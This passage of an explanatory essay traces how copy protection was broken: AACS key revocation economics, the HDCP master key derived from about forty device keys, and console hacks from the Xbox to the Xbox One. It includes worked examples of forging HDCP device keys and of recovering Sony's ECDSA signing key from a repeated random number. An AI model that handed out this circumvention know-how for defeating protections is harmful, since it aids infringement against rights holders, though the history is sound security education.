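AACS LA maintained that its system had worked. Ayers said the attacks were on individual players and "don't represent hacks of AACS itself". Doherty compared them to finding someone's house keys in the street, which wouldn't mean the lock was faulty.

Replacing the keys worked as designed. New discs stopped accepting WinDVD's old keys, customers only had to download a free update, and nobody had to throw away a hardware player. A leaked CSS key had led to all the others within days, but the leaked AACS keys did not expose the rest of the system, in large part because AACS used a strong cipher. The tree's special advantage was that it could exclude one player among millions, but replacing the keys of a popular PC program made little use of that ability.

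Doherty's comparison fails for discs that people had already bought, since nobody could change the locks on those. The first processing key still unlocked about 13 months of releases. Sui concluded that AACS would have difficulty achieving perfect forward secrecy, which keeps earlier messages safe when a long-term key leaks. His reason was that customers expect a player to open discs from any year, and anyone who copies the player's keys can open them too.

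Revocation could still be worthwhile if films earned most of their money before attackers found the next key. Princeton CITP modelled this in January 2007. In the model, the extra revenue that protection brings from a disc declines exponentially after release, with a time constant of *L* days. Attackers compromise a new player every *C* days on average. If both sides play their best strategies, the studios keep a share of roughly

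C / (C + L).

When *C* equals *L*, they keep half. The researchers had no good data for either number, but expected *C* to be weeks and *L* months. If *C* is 41 days and *L* is 180, they keep 19%. One reader thought *L* was much shorter, because no title in the DVD top ten had been there for more than five weeks. If *L* is 30 days and *C* is still 41, they keep 58%.

The model favors the studios in one respect, because it assumes they can exclude a compromised player from all later discs as soon as an attacker uses it. In 2007 this took about 100 days, and the discs released in the meantime could be decrypted from the first day. If the delay is *D* days, and attackers can start on the next player only when its new keys reach the shops, the share has to be multiplied by C / (C + D). With *D* at 100, the two results fall to about 5% and 17%. By this calculation, revoking keys immediately would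 have more than tripled the studios' share, but it would have left paying customers with players that could not play new discs until an update was ready.

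## How was the HDCP master key obtained?

A Blu-ray player removes the AACS encryption from a film, decompresses it and sends the pictures down a cable to the television, and an owner could record them on the way. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts the film again before it enters the cable. In a news report, *HDCP Master Key Confirmed; Blu-ray Content Vulnerable* (2010), the computer scientist Keith Irwin explained that this encryption stops people from recording the signal on the cable, while the exchange of keys beforehand stops them from building a recorder that poses as a television. Manufacturers get keys only if they guarantee not to make such a recorder.

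### How two devices reach the same number

Digital Content Protection LLC, an Intel subsidiary, issues the keys. It holds the HDCP master key, a secret 40-by-40 matrix of 56-bit numbers.

Each device has a public identifier of 40 binary digits, exactly 20 of which are ones. It also has a private device key, which is a list of 40 numbers. To make a player's device key, the company adds the 20 rows of the matrix that match the positions of the ones in the player's identifier. For a screen, it adds the 20 matching columns instead. In both cases, it keeps only the last 56 bits of each number in the result.

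When an owner connects a player to a screen, the two devices exchange identifiers. Each device then adds up the twenty numbers in its own private key that correspond to the 1s in the other's identifier. Both get the same total, which they use to check each other and to encrypt the film.

A smaller system shows why the totals agree. Suppose identifiers have four digits, two of them ones, and the company's secret matrix is this:

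| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Row 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Row 3 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Row 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 8 |

A player with the identifier 1100 gets the sum of rows 1 and 2, which is (8, 10, 8, 10). A screen with the identifier 1001 gets the sum of columns 1 and 4, which is (9, 9, 11, 10). The player adds the first and fourth numbers in its key, 8 + 10, and gets 18. The screen adds the first and second numbers in its key, 9 + 9, and also gets 18.

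Both have added, in different orders, the same four entries of the matrix, where rows 1 and 2 cross columns 1 and 4: 3 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 18. In the real system, 400 entries contribute to each total. An eavesdropper sees both identifiers but has neither private key, so he can't work out the total.

### Making a key out of other keys

The weakness is that private keys are only sums of rows or columns, so anyone who has several can add and subtract them. Suppose an attacker has extracted the keys of players 1100, 0011 and 1010 and wants the key of player 0101, which he has never seen. Digit by digit, 1100 + 0011 − 1010 = 0101. The same calculation works on the private keys:

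| Player | How the key arises | Private key |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | Rows 1 + 2 | 8, 10, 8, 10 |
| 0011 | Rows 3 + 4 | 11, 7, 7, 10 |
| 1010 | Rows 1 + 3 | 12, 9, 5, 8 |
| 0101, made by the attacker | First key + second key − third key | 7, 8, 10, 12 |

The last line is what the company would get by adding rows 2 and 4, though the attacker has never seen the matrix. The forged key also works with the screen from the earlier example. The forged player adds 7 and 12, the screen adds 9 and 10, and both get 19.

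The attacker can't combine these three keys to make the keys of players 0110 or 1001. If he also extracts the key of player 0110, he can make the remaining one, since 1100 + 0011 − 0110 = 1001. Four independent keys, meaning that none is a combination of the others, therefore give him the keys of all six possible players.

Real identifiers have forty digits, so forty suitable keys are enough. Princeton CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes* (2006) presented this as a conspiracy of forty devices against a victim. The victim's private key consists of forty unknown numbers, and each conspiring device can supply one equation by calculating the total it would share with the victim. Solving the forty equations requires only school algebra, and a computer can do it in seconds.

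A random set of 40 keys may contain some redundant ones. In a simulation of 10,000 sets, 40 random keys were enough to recover the master key 29.5% of the time, 44 were enough 94% of the time and 50 were enough 99.9% of the time. Because devices give out their identifiers freely, attackers could check whether a set would be enough before extracting any private keys.

### The proof of 2001

That simulation comes from *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, by Crosby, Goldberg and three colleagues, who presented the attack at a workshop on 5 November 2001. One of the three, David Wagner, had given evidence against the DVD association.

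Intel's specification explained how devices should use their private keys but not how the licensing company generated them, so the researchers proved that a secret matrix must exist rather than assuming it. A device's identifier can be a combination of two other devices' identifiers. Any partner it connects to calculates a total by adding up numbers, so the partner's total for the combined identifier is the same combination of its totals for the two originals. The device with the combined identifier must match that total with every possible partner, which means its private key must behave like the same combination of the two original private keys.

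A 40-by-40 matrix could therefore describe whatever method the company used, and enough device keys would reveal that matrix. Crosby and colleagues concluded that every scheme with this interface was insecure, so the company couldn't fix HDCP by finding a better way to choose keys. Having the company sign the identifiers would also achieve little, because it would stop attackers from inventing new devices but not from cloning licensed ones or eavesdropping on them.

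The attack also made revocation useless. HDCP players check a list of revoked identifiers before they send a film, but an attacker with the matrix can switch to a new identifier whenever the company revokes the old one. Each identifier consists of twenty ones and twenty zeros, so there are about 138 billion possible identifiers.

The researchers listed several ways to get forty keys. An attacker could take apart forty devices or forty video programs, or become a licensee. The licence agreement offered 10,000 keys for $16,000, a rate of $64 for forty. The researchers wrote that the company in effect "sells a large portion of its master secret" to every licensee.

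The flaw had been known since the early 1980s, when the engineer Rolf Blom published a very similar scheme and saw at once that users could break it by pooling their keys. HDCP's designers told Crosby and his colleagues that the whole system had to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, a tenth of what Anderson counted in a typical smartcard. The researchers estimated that standard cryptography would have needed just under 30,000. In Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006), Felten noted that HDCP closely resembled Diffie–Hellman key agreement, a well-known secure method, but used simple addition in place of the hard mathematics. He suspected that the designers knew what they wanted but couldn't fit it within their limits.

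Crosby and colleagues advised the industry to abandon HDCP and use conventional cryptography. Five years later, their paper had changed nobody's plans, as far as Felten could tell. He thought it "virtually certain" that somebody would publish the matrix within a few years.

### Leak or calculation?

According to BGR, somebody posted the matrix on Pastebin, a text-sharing website, on 13 September 2010, with instructions for making device keys from it. Intel tested the matrix and confirmed on 16 September that the keys worked.

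Many reports called this a leak, including Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* and Felten's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* at Princeton CITP. Intel spokesman Tom Waldrop told a Washington television station that the company believed somebody had computed the key and that nobody inside had leaked it (Mastis 2010, *Intel Confirms HDCP Master Key for Blu-ray Is Real*). But he told Prince (2010), in *Intel Investigating HDCP Master Key Exposure*, that Intel was still investigating how someone "might have determined it". Crosby said he wasn't surprised, since millions of homes had HDCP devices and the keys from about forty of them were enough to compute the master key.

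Fourteen years later, segher and Wanda (2024) said they had been involved. They told their story in *The Master Key*, a talk on 28 December 2024 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. The abstract, 38C3's *The master key* (2024), lists their sources as public material and "a bunch of cheapish hardware".

The people seeking the master key first looked for HDCP keys in firmware updates, the files that manufacturers publish to update their products. They found one key, then another, and ended up with between seven and nine. They considered getting more from Mac laptops but couldn't easily extract them.

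Wanda was then reverse-engineering Nvidia graphics chips for Nouveau, a project to write an open-source driver for them. Each graphics card had its own HDCP key, which Nvidia stored in encrypted form, but the secret for decrypting it was the same on every card of that type. Flaws in the chip's security processor exposed this shared secret. This was a class break, because the group could then read the HDCP key of any card of that type it could buy. Nvidia had already fixed the flaws in later chips, so the method worked only on a narrow range of older models.

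A colleague known as Bushing bought about 45 of these cards from the online shop Newegg. He later returned them, and the group made a profit because the shop refunded the current price rather than the price he had paid. The group offered the finished matrix to WikiLeaks, which declined, and then posted it on Pastebin.

Several pieces of evidence support the account. The 45 cards and at least seven other keys make at least 52, slightly more than the number that almost always sufficed in the 2001 simulation. The method was also practical. By early 2011 an academic group had independently recovered the master secret from 41 ordinary monitors, using standard equipment and leaving no visible damage. segher has also done similar work, including helping to derive the private keys of the PlayStation 3. Intel's first guess was also that somebody had computed the key.

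None of this proves who obtained the key. By 2024 anyone could study the published matrix and the 2001 paper, and a skilled person could have used them to invent a convincing story. Because of the way HDCP's arithmetic wraps around, many slightly different matrices produce equally valid keys. The speakers said they had filled the undetermined parts with random noise so that nobody could work out which devices they had used. A slide shows the command that started the random number generator with the value 42. Someone might be able to test their account better by repeating the calculation with the same software and looking for the same noise in the Pastebin matrix. A match would be very unlikely to be a coincidence.

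Even without that test, their account is the most likely. A leak from Intel would need an insider, and nobody has produced evidence of one, while the calculation needed only products that anyone could buy. But a licensee who had bought 10,000 keys could have done the same calculation, so a licensee is a third possible source, besides an Intel insider and outside attackers.

### Nine years from proof to key

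| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| HDCP specification, 17 February 2000 | Proof presented, 5 November 2001 | 1 year 9 months |
| Proof presented, 5 November 2001 | Master key published, 13 September 2010 | 8 years 10 months |
| HDCP specification, 17 February 2000 | Master key published, 13 September 2010 | 10 years 7 months |

These intervals start at the date of the specification because the first retail sale has no firm date. Products may have followed much later. In late 2001, Crosby and colleagues still called HDCP a "proposed" system and didn't know whether television manufacturers would adopt it. Wide use came later still. From January 2005, European manufacturers had to include HDCP if they wanted to label a television "HD ready", and the master key came out five years and eight months after that requirement began.

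The time to compromise is therefore at most ten years and seven months. It may be much shorter, because some owners seem to have bypassed HDCP without the master key. In *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links*, the hardware engineer Andrew Huang later described a device that used the master key. A reader replied that people had already built boxes to remove the encryption, using decryption chips made for licensed televisions, but gave no dates. Such a box would count as a public working break, although the company could revoke the box's key.

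The HDCP master key stayed private for almost nine years after the proof, apparently because few capable people thought it worth deriving for most of that time. The calculation already took only seconds in 2001, and forty keys were never very expensive. The speakers say they derived the matrix in 2010, the same year Wanda was working on the Nvidia chips, which suggests the job took a small group months at most.

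### What the master key was good for

One reason for the lack of interest is that the signal in the cable is uncompressed, which makes a copied film very large. At 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, three bytes per pixel and 24 frames a second, a two-hour film comes to about a terabyte, while the compressed version fits on a 50-gigabyte disc. A pirate could compress the recording again, as Irwin pointed out, but would lose some quality. People had also been decrypting the discs directly since December 2006, so by 2010 the master key gave film pirates little they didn't already have.

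The master key also didn't lead to a program like DeCSS because, according to a report that Schneier quoted in *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (2010), using the key required custom hardware. Waldrop said that somebody would have to make a chip, at considerable expense. But in November 2011, fourteen months after the key appeared, The Register's *Cheap-as-chips kit smashes Intel's HD video encryption* (2011) reported that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had used the key with about $200 of equipment. They avoided the expense of manufacturing a chip by using an FPGA, which its owner can rewire by programming it.

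Intel's other defence was legal. It told CNET, as TechSpot reported, that several hundred licensees would go on using HDCP. If anyone sold a device based on the published key, Intel could go to court, particularly under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that prohibits circumventing copy protection and selling tools to do so.

The law couldn't make the matrix secret again and was little use against anonymous people with no product to sell, but it was much more effective against companies. A television manufacturer has an address, a brand and shops that stock its products, so it had good reason to keep paying for a licence even though it could now make its own keys. Felten expected the big manufacturers to do so. He called HDCP "a dead letter" as security, but thought it had always been more useful for shaping the electronics market.

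Huang's device shows how far the law could influence a design. It laid text, such as Twitter messages, over a television picture. Huang used the master key to encrypt only the new pixels and left the film's own pixels encrypted. The more obvious design would have decrypted the film, added the text and encrypted the result. He argued that because his device never decrypted the film, it didn't circumvent anything and the DMCA couldn't apply. It went on sale in 2011, and the same hardware could probably have supported a decrypting version if the law had allowed one.

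The DMCA also discouraged researchers from publishing flaws. The Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson said in 2001 that he had found flaws in HDCP but wouldn't publish them for fear of legal action. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Intel investigates how anti-piracy HDCP protocol was exposed*, he added that they were "not hard to find". Irwin and Crosby's group found the same weakness that year and published it, so his silence didn't keep it secret.

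### What HDCP 2 changed

Intel had a replacement before the master key became public. The first specification for HDCP 2 dates from October 2008, and *Reposted* (2012), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, describes it as everything its predecessor was not. HDCP 2 uses standard encryption, including AES and RSA. Each screen has its own RSA key and a certificate signed by the licensing company. The keys aren't calculated from a common matrix, so an attacker who extracts forty of them can't calculate any others. To fake a new screen, he would need the company's signing key, which no device contains.

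HDCP 2.1 used better components, but its overall design was still flawed. In 2012 Green showed that an attacker could recover the key for a connection. Version 2.2, which 4K discs later required, fixed this in October 2012 by changing the messages devices exchange, and nobody had to replace a master key.

Tim Güneysu, who led the Bochum group, told CDRinfo that the old weakness would persist for years because newer devices had to work with older ones. In November 2015 the Chinese company LegendSky began selling a box that identified itself to a 4K player as an HDCP 2.2 screen, then passed the film on under the old version of HDCP, for which anyone could make keys. Warner Bros. and Digital Content Protection sued LegendSky the following month. LegendSky argued that the box converted the protection rather than removing it, and the parties settled in May 2016.

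## How long did game consoles hold out, and why did the times differ?

The makers of film players mainly wanted to stop copying. A console maker also wants to control which programs its customers run, because it often sells the machine cheaply and earns its money from games. Andrew Huang, who later built the HDCP text device, was a doctoral student at MIT when Microsoft launched the first Xbox. In his conference slides *Keeping Secrets In Hardware*, Huang (2002) estimated that Microsoft lost $100 to $200 on each console and had to sell each buyer about 20 games to break even. A customer who used an Xbox as a cheap Linux computer and bought no games therefore cost Microsoft money, as a pirate did.

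### Steil's table

Michael Steil, a programmer who had helped put Linux on the Xbox, showed a table of hacking times at a Berlin conference in December 2007. He published an updated version in Steil (2010), *Playstation 3 Hacking*. These are its games machines:

| Console | Year in the table | Time until hacked | Hackers' aim, according to Steil |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | 1999 | Unknown | Piracy |
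| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months | Homebrew |
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | Linux, homebrew |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | 6 months | Homebrew |
| PSP | 2004 | 2 months | Homebrew |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Linux, homebrew |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | "Not yet" in 2007; 4 years in 2010 | Piracy, homebrew |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | Linux |

Steil counted a console as hacked when its owner could run Linux or homebrew, which is software that hobbyists write without the console maker's permission. He left out hacks that only made a console accept copied games.

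The figures are rough, because Steil gave no dates for the hacks and his time for the iPhone dropped from one month to 11 days between versions. He saw a clear correlation between better security and longer survival, with two exceptions. The GameCube had weak protection but lasted a year, because hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox. The PlayStation 3 lasted far longer than the Xbox 360, although its protection was about as elaborate.

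One reader objected that the table put very different breaks in one column. The first Xbox's flaws let an owner take control of the console from the moment it started, and Microsoft could do little about consoles it had already sold. The Xbox 360's flaw was an error in software that could be updated, and Microsoft soon corrected it.

### One key in every Xbox

The Xbox was mostly made of PC parts. Its processor would normally have started from a flash memory chip that an owner could replace, so Microsoft hid 512 bytes of startup code and a 128-bit key in the southbridge, the chip that links the processor to the drives and controllers. This code, called the boot ROM, decrypted the next program from flash memory and ran it only if the decrypted copy had a particular number near its end. That program decrypted and checked the operating system, which then checked the signature on each game.

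The safest place for the secret was the processor itself, but putting it there would have prevented Microsoft from buying cheap standard processors, as Steil had explained in an earlier paper, *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (2005). Microsoft put it in the southbridge instead, so the code and the key had to cross the circuit board unencrypted every time the console started. A former Microsoft employee confirmed that the designers thought nobody could read such a fast connection.

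Huang described how he read it in an MIT memo of 26 May 2002, also called *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*. He first considered taking the southbridge apart, but a specialist company would have charged around $10,000, according to his online log, *bunnie's adventures hacking the Xbox*. Tapping the main memory would have meant connecting to 128 data lines, and tapping the processor at least 64, but the link between the southbridge and the neighbouring chip had only ten signals. A commercial analyser for that link cost more than $25,000, so Huang had an adapter board made for $33 and connected it to a programmable chip he was already using for his thesis.

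Every Xbox held the same key, so Huang had to do this only once. The check on the decrypted program was also worthless. Steil explained that the designers had expected a change to any byte to garble everything after it, including the number that the boot ROM looked for. But their cipher, RC4, decrypts each byte independently. Anyone with the key could therefore alter the program, leave the number intact and make the console accept unsigned software and copied games.

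Owners still had to modify their own machines with a modchip, a small circuit that replaced or overrode the flash memory. Early modchips needed 31 soldered wires, and later ones needed nine. The first, the Xtender, came out in May 2002, according to Hackaday's *How the Xbox Was Hacked* (2018) and The Register's *Xbox hackers take legal advice followed by an early bath* (2002). The Xbox had gone on sale on 15 November 2001, so the time to compromise was about six months. Steil's figure of four months may refer to an earlier private success.

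Huang posted the contents of the Xbox's flash chip a week after the launch, and someone from Microsoft phoned him within twelve hours. In June 2002, a group called Enigmah-X abandoned its own modchip after talking to lawyers, but told its followers that there were plenty of other chips and methods.

### The Wii and the Xbox 360

The makers of the next consoles put the boot ROM inside the processor, where a tap like Huang's could not reach it. The Wii was still easy to hack. A group of Wii hackers, fail0verflow, described how it was done in their talk *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* on 29 December 2010. Chips that made the disc drive accept copied games were available almost from launch. The hacker known as bushing first showed unsigned code running on a Wii in December 2007, 13 months after the console's launch.

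That doesn't fit Steil's figure of one month. *Console Hacking 2008* (marcan and bushing, 2008) lists compatibility with the GameCube among the Wii's design goals, so he may have been counting Linux running in the mode the Wii used for older GameCube games.

Nintendo had also made a mistake in the code that checked signatures by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of programs. The group estimated that Nintendo built 30 million consoles, out of 73 million sold, before correcting it. Over three years Nintendo issued nine updates, eight of them mainly to close holes. The group's program for launching homebrew had a million users, equal to only about 1.4% of the consoles sold.

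The Xbox 360 was much harder to break. It encrypted its main memory, and some updates blew tiny fuses in the processor so that the owner couldn't go back to an older version. A hypervisor, a small program that ran beneath the operating system and had final control over memory, allowed only signed code to run.

Other software requests services from the hypervisor by number. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2007-1220*, two versions of the hypervisor checked only the lower half of this 64-bit number but used the whole number to find the code to run. An attacker could put an acceptable value in the lower half and use the upper half to make the hypervisor run their own code.

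The finder's advisory, Anonymous Hacker (2007), *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, gives the dates:

| Date | Event | Days since launch, 22 November 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2006 | Microsoft releases the first version with the flaw | 343 |
| 16 November 2006 | Unsigned code runs in the hypervisor | 359 |
| 30 December 2006 | Public demonstration | 403 |
| 9 January 2007 | Microsoft releases a patch | 413 |
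| 28 February 2007 | Full details published | 463 |

Steil's figure of twelve months evidently runs to the private success in November. The flaw did not exist for more than eleven of those months, and the hackers needed at most 16 days once Microsoft had introduced it. The figure therefore reflects how long Microsoft avoided such a mistake more than how long a mistake could survive. By the time other people could use the method, the January update had blocked it on every console that had installed the update.

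A later attack, which hackers called the JTAG hack, also relied on a flaw that Microsoft could fix. According to one of Steil's readers, homebrew became practical on the Xbox 360 only around the end of 2009, and then only on a limited number of consoles.

Attackers eventually turned to fault injection. Free60's project page, *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, opens with the view of Felix Domke, one of the console's leading hackers, that software attacks on it mostly didn't work. In August 2011 a hacker called GliGli published an attack on the startup checks, in which each program computes the hash of the next one and compares it with the expected value. A pulse on the processor's reset line, too short to restart it, could disrupt this comparison so that the processor accepted the wrong program. The pulse often failed, but the console could keep trying until it worked. Giller's *Implementing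 Electrical Glitching Attacks* (2015) compared the method to clock glitching and noted that it relied on an exposed pin.

Each owner had to open the console and solder in a chip, so this was not a class break. Microsoft made later models harder to glitch. Owners also had reason not to refuse updates, because new games required current software and Microsoft could ban modified consoles from its online service. DeBusschere and McCambridge (2012), in *Modern Game Console Exploitation*, considered such online measures the best modern protection.

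The first software attack on fully updated Xbox 360 consoles came on 3 March 2025, when the security engineer Ryan Miceli published Bad Update. He wrote in *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* (I Code 4 Coffee, 2025) that the hypervisor had only one known software bug before his, and that a compiler had probably caused the previous one. Miceli had searched the hypervisor for flaws almost 15 years earlier and found nothing of note, then returned after seven years of professional security work. According to *You Can Now Hack Any Xbox 360 With Just A USB Thumb* (Time Extension, 2025), the attack works on every model and needs a USB stick and the trial version of a game.

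### A repeated random number

Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in Japan on 11 November 2006 with an option called OtherOS, which let owners install Linux. A hypervisor blocked Linux from using some of the hardware, including 3D graphics.

| Date | Event | Approximate time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | Sony sells a slimmer model without OtherOS | 2 years 10 months |
| January 2010 | George Hotz, known for hacking the iPhone, breaks into the hypervisor | 3 years 2 months |
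| April 2010 | Sony removes OtherOS from older consoles through an update | 3 years 5 months |
| August 2010 | A company announces PSJailbreak, a USB device for running copied games and homebrew | 3 years 9 months |
| 29 December 2010 | fail0verflow presents the signing error | 4 years 1 month |

Hotz's attack used fault injection on the memory connection. It was unreliable, and at first nobody knew what to do with the result. PSJailbreak was much more practical. It exploited a bug in how the operating system handled USB devices, and left the hypervisor and the separate security processor intact. Neither prevented piracy, because the hypervisor didn't check whether the operating system's code was signed. A fail0verflow speaker said that breaking 20% of the security was enough to do everything Sony wanted to prevent.

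The group then attacked the signatures themselves. It read the encrypted signatures by exploiting a bug in a loader, one of the programs that check and decrypt other programs inside the security processor. Before running anything, the loader copied in Sony's revocation list, which named compromised programs that it should not run. The loader did not check the length stated in the list, so the group could use an oversized list to overwrite the loader's own code.

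Sony signed its software with ECDSA, a standard method based on elliptic curves. The slides, bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010), *Console Hacking 2010*, set out the mathematics. The signer has a private key, *k*. To sign a program, the signer computes its hash, *e*, and picks a secret random number, *m*. The signature consists of two numbers, *R* and *S*. The signer obtains *R* from *m* by a calculation that nobody knows how to reverse, and then computes

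S = (e + kR) / m.

These calculations use remainders after division by a large prime number, but the ordinary rules of algebra still apply. The console can check *R* and *S* with a public key and doesn't need *k* or *m*.

An attacker who has one signed program knows *e*, *R* and *S*. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *m*, which he can't solve. More signatures should not help, because each adds a new random number as well as a new equation, so he always has one more unknown than equations.

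Sony used the same *m* every time. Two signatures therefore gave two equations with only two unknowns:

S₁ = (e₁ + kR) / m

S₂ = (e₂ + kR) / m

Subtracting one from the other removes the private key, so that

m = (e₁ − e₂) / (S₁ − S₂),

and the attacker can put *m* back into the first equation:

k = (mS₁ − e₁) / R.

Suppose, for example, that the private key *k* is 7, the repeated number *m* is 5 and *R* is 3. A program with the hash 4 gets the signature value (4 + 21) / 5 = 5, and another with the hash 14 gets (14 + 21) / 5 = 7. The attacker divides the difference between the hashes, 10, by the difference between the signature values, 2, and gets *m* = 5. Then *k* = (5 × 5 − 4) / 3 = 7. The attacker can tell that the signer repeated a number because the same *m* always produces the same *R*.

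No PlayStation 3 contained Sony's private keys, so in a sound system an attacker could take apart any number of consoles without finding them, as with the signing key in HDCP 2. But Sony had in effect published the keys with its software, and the group could now make signatures that any console would accept as Sony's.

Engadget's *Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail* (2010), published the day of the talk, reported that the group had keys for several parts of the system but not for games, because it hadn't yet decrypted the loader that checks games. Within a week, Hotz published the root key, which let anyone sign any code for the console, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011). Sony could update most of the programs in the startup chain, but not the first one or the loader that started the other loaders.

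### The Switch and the later PlayStations

The Nintendo Switch went on sale on 3 March 2017, and its protection failed because of an error much like the one in Sony's loader. Its Nvidia processor has a recovery mode in which the boot ROM accepts commands over USB. For one kind of request, the boot ROM copied as much data as the sender asked for, without checking that it would fit. The excess overwrote the stored address of the code the processor would run next, so the sender could make it run their own code before the console had checked any signature.

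Kate Temkin and the hacking group ReSwitched published the flaw on 23 April 2018, nearly 14 months after the Switch launched. Other groups had found it independently. Hackers had already run homebrew on Switches with certain older software, but Nintendo could fix those flaws with updates. It couldn't patch the boot ROM in consoles it had already sold, so it could fix this one only in new consoles. An owner needed a USB cable and a cheap improvised part to start the recovery mode, but didn't have to open the console.

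Sony's next two consoles had no comparable public failure in their early years. fail0verflow showed Linux running on a PlayStation 4 in December 2015, 25 months after its launch. Hackers published an attack on the PlayStation 5's operating system in October 2022, after 23 months, but it worked only on older software and did not defeat the hypervisor. Microsoft's Xbox One lasted more than a decade after release, longer than either, according to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*.

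### Linux or piracy?

Steil argued that hobbyists do the difficult work of breaking a console's protection because they want to run Linux or their own programs, and that piracy follows as a side effect. In 2005 he had pointed out that Microsoft used one lock against Linux users, homebrew programmers and pirates, which gave all three a reason to attack it. Sony supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, and open-source programmers did not attack that console's protection.

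The PlayStation 3 seemed to confirm this. Steil thought the time it took to hack the console should be counted from when Sony removed OtherOS, the feature that let owners install Linux. The slim model dropped it in September 2009, and PSJailbreak came out in August 2010, about a year later, which matches his figure for the Xbox 360. He even claimed that if Sony had kept OtherOS, the PlayStation 3 would have been the first console never to be hacked.

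Some evidence from the time supports him. Huang noted in his log that people were trying to put Linux on the Xbox within a week of its launch. On the day of the 2010 talk, the fail0verflow member marcan wrote on Slashdot (2010) that outsiders had known basically nothing about the PlayStation 3 about ten months earlier, which suggests that few people had been studying it.

Steil's readers were not convinced. One, whom others addressed as John, said it was a joke to call piracy a side effect. He said teams spent thousands of dollars developing hacks and then sold modchips for $150, a price they could hardly expect hobbyists to pay. He also said that several Linux hackers belonged to groups that released pirated games, and that one early Xbox hack had circulated as a tool for pirates before it was publicly released as a Linux loader. He said he had once written a hack for piracy himself and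 included some anti-piracy features as cover.

Domke, who had worked on the Xbox 360's hypervisor flaw, replied that the people who find a flaw are usually not the ones who sell it. He said Huang had used less than $200 of equipment and had destroyed one console, which was unnecessary. He argued that hacking doesn't attract investors because nobody can know in advance whether it will succeed, but that companies have a reason to pay for a product once someone has shown that a device can be broken. Domke accepted that pirates had made the Xbox 360 drive hack and that PSJailbreak was an exception to his rule.

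Investors do sometimes take that risk, as Chris Cary did with Sky's television cards. Domke acknowledged that pay-TV might be different. For consoles, Domke's account fits the first Xbox and the hypervisor flaw better than John's does, although John was right that pirates were sometimes first.

The best reason to doubt Steil's larger claim is the PlayStation 2, which his own table lists as broken by pirates even though Sony supported Linux on it. Some readers also doubted that the company behind PSJailbreak could have developed and sold its product in the four months after Sony removed OtherOS from older consoles. The product was advertised for running copied games, and it didn't bring Linux back. Another reader pointed out that Hotz had used OtherOS to get into the hypervisor, so the option helped attackers even as it gave them a reason to leave the console alone.

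OtherOS probably delayed the break, but pirates would have wanted to attack the PlayStation 3 regardless of whether Sony allowed Linux. Sony's signing error had been there all along, and exploiting it took only school algebra once someone could read two signatures. Hobbyists found it about four months after PSJailbreak gave them access to the console. The four years that the console held out are therefore a poor measure of how strong its protection was.

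### Different dates for the same console

Steil ignored the Xbox 360's drive hack, as Domke confirmed. In 2006, before the hypervisor flaw was demonstrated, pirates changed the disc drive's software so that it reported copied discs as originals. The console still ran only signed code, so the hack didn't help people who wanted to run Linux, but games publishers had already lost much of what they wanted from the lock. The drive hack also helped the hypervisor attack a little. That attack started from an altered copy of the game *King Kong*, and a modified drive was the easiest way to load it, though Domke said that an owner could swap discs by hand instead.

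| Stage in the Xbox 360's record | Months after launch |
|---|---|
| Copied games run, through the drive | Under 13 |
| Unsigned code runs in private | 12 |
| Details of the hypervisor flaw become public | 15 |
| Reset glitch published | 69 |
| Software attack works on every model | 231 |

The time to compromise is 15 months if only running unsigned code counts, and less than 13 if copied games count as extracted content. But an owner who installed every update had to wait nearly six years to run his own programs, and more than 19 years to do so without opening the case.

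## Why did the Xbox One last twelve years?

Microsoft designed the Xbox One, its third console, after hackers had read a key off the first Xbox's circuit board and interfered with the Xbox 360 through its reset line. The Xbox One went on sale on 22 November 2013. Dave Weston, Microsoft's director of operating system security, later called it "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced" (Woods, in *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft's "Most Secure Product Ever", Has Finally*). Tony Chen, an engineer who had worked on the design, explained it in a 2019 talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*. He wrote in the abstract that hackers had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, but that "this trend has come to an end".

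### Trusting a single chip

Chen assumed that the attacker would be the owner, who could open the console. According to an attendee's notes, 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1*, the designers trusted only the main chip, because its parts were too small for an owner to alter at a reasonable price. They assumed that the owner could connect equipment to every pin and change anything in the flash memory, on the disk or in the main memory. They wanted an attack to cost more than about ten games, or $600, and didn't try to stop someone with a semiconductor laboratory.

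A small security processor inside the main chip handles the secret keys. Xbox One Research's *Platform Security processor (AMD PSP)*, a page by hobbyists who document the console, explains that only code running on that processor can use its keys. The chip decrypts a game and re-encrypts it with a different key before putting it in main memory, so someone who tapped the memory would get nothing readable.

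The console also removes access to keys as it starts. The boot ROM can use a global key, but no later program can. Each program in the startup chain gets the keys for its own stage and loses them when the next stage begins. As on the Xbox 360, fuses block a return to older software versions.

The keys also change between software versions. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) calls this a "morphing key tree". Someone who breaks one version can't use that break to decrypt the next version, or new games that require it. AACS had a similar aim, but its licensing body had to wait for other companies to update their players. Microsoft wrote the console's software itself, and its online service could refuse any console that hadn't installed the latest update.

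### The code that Microsoft could not replace

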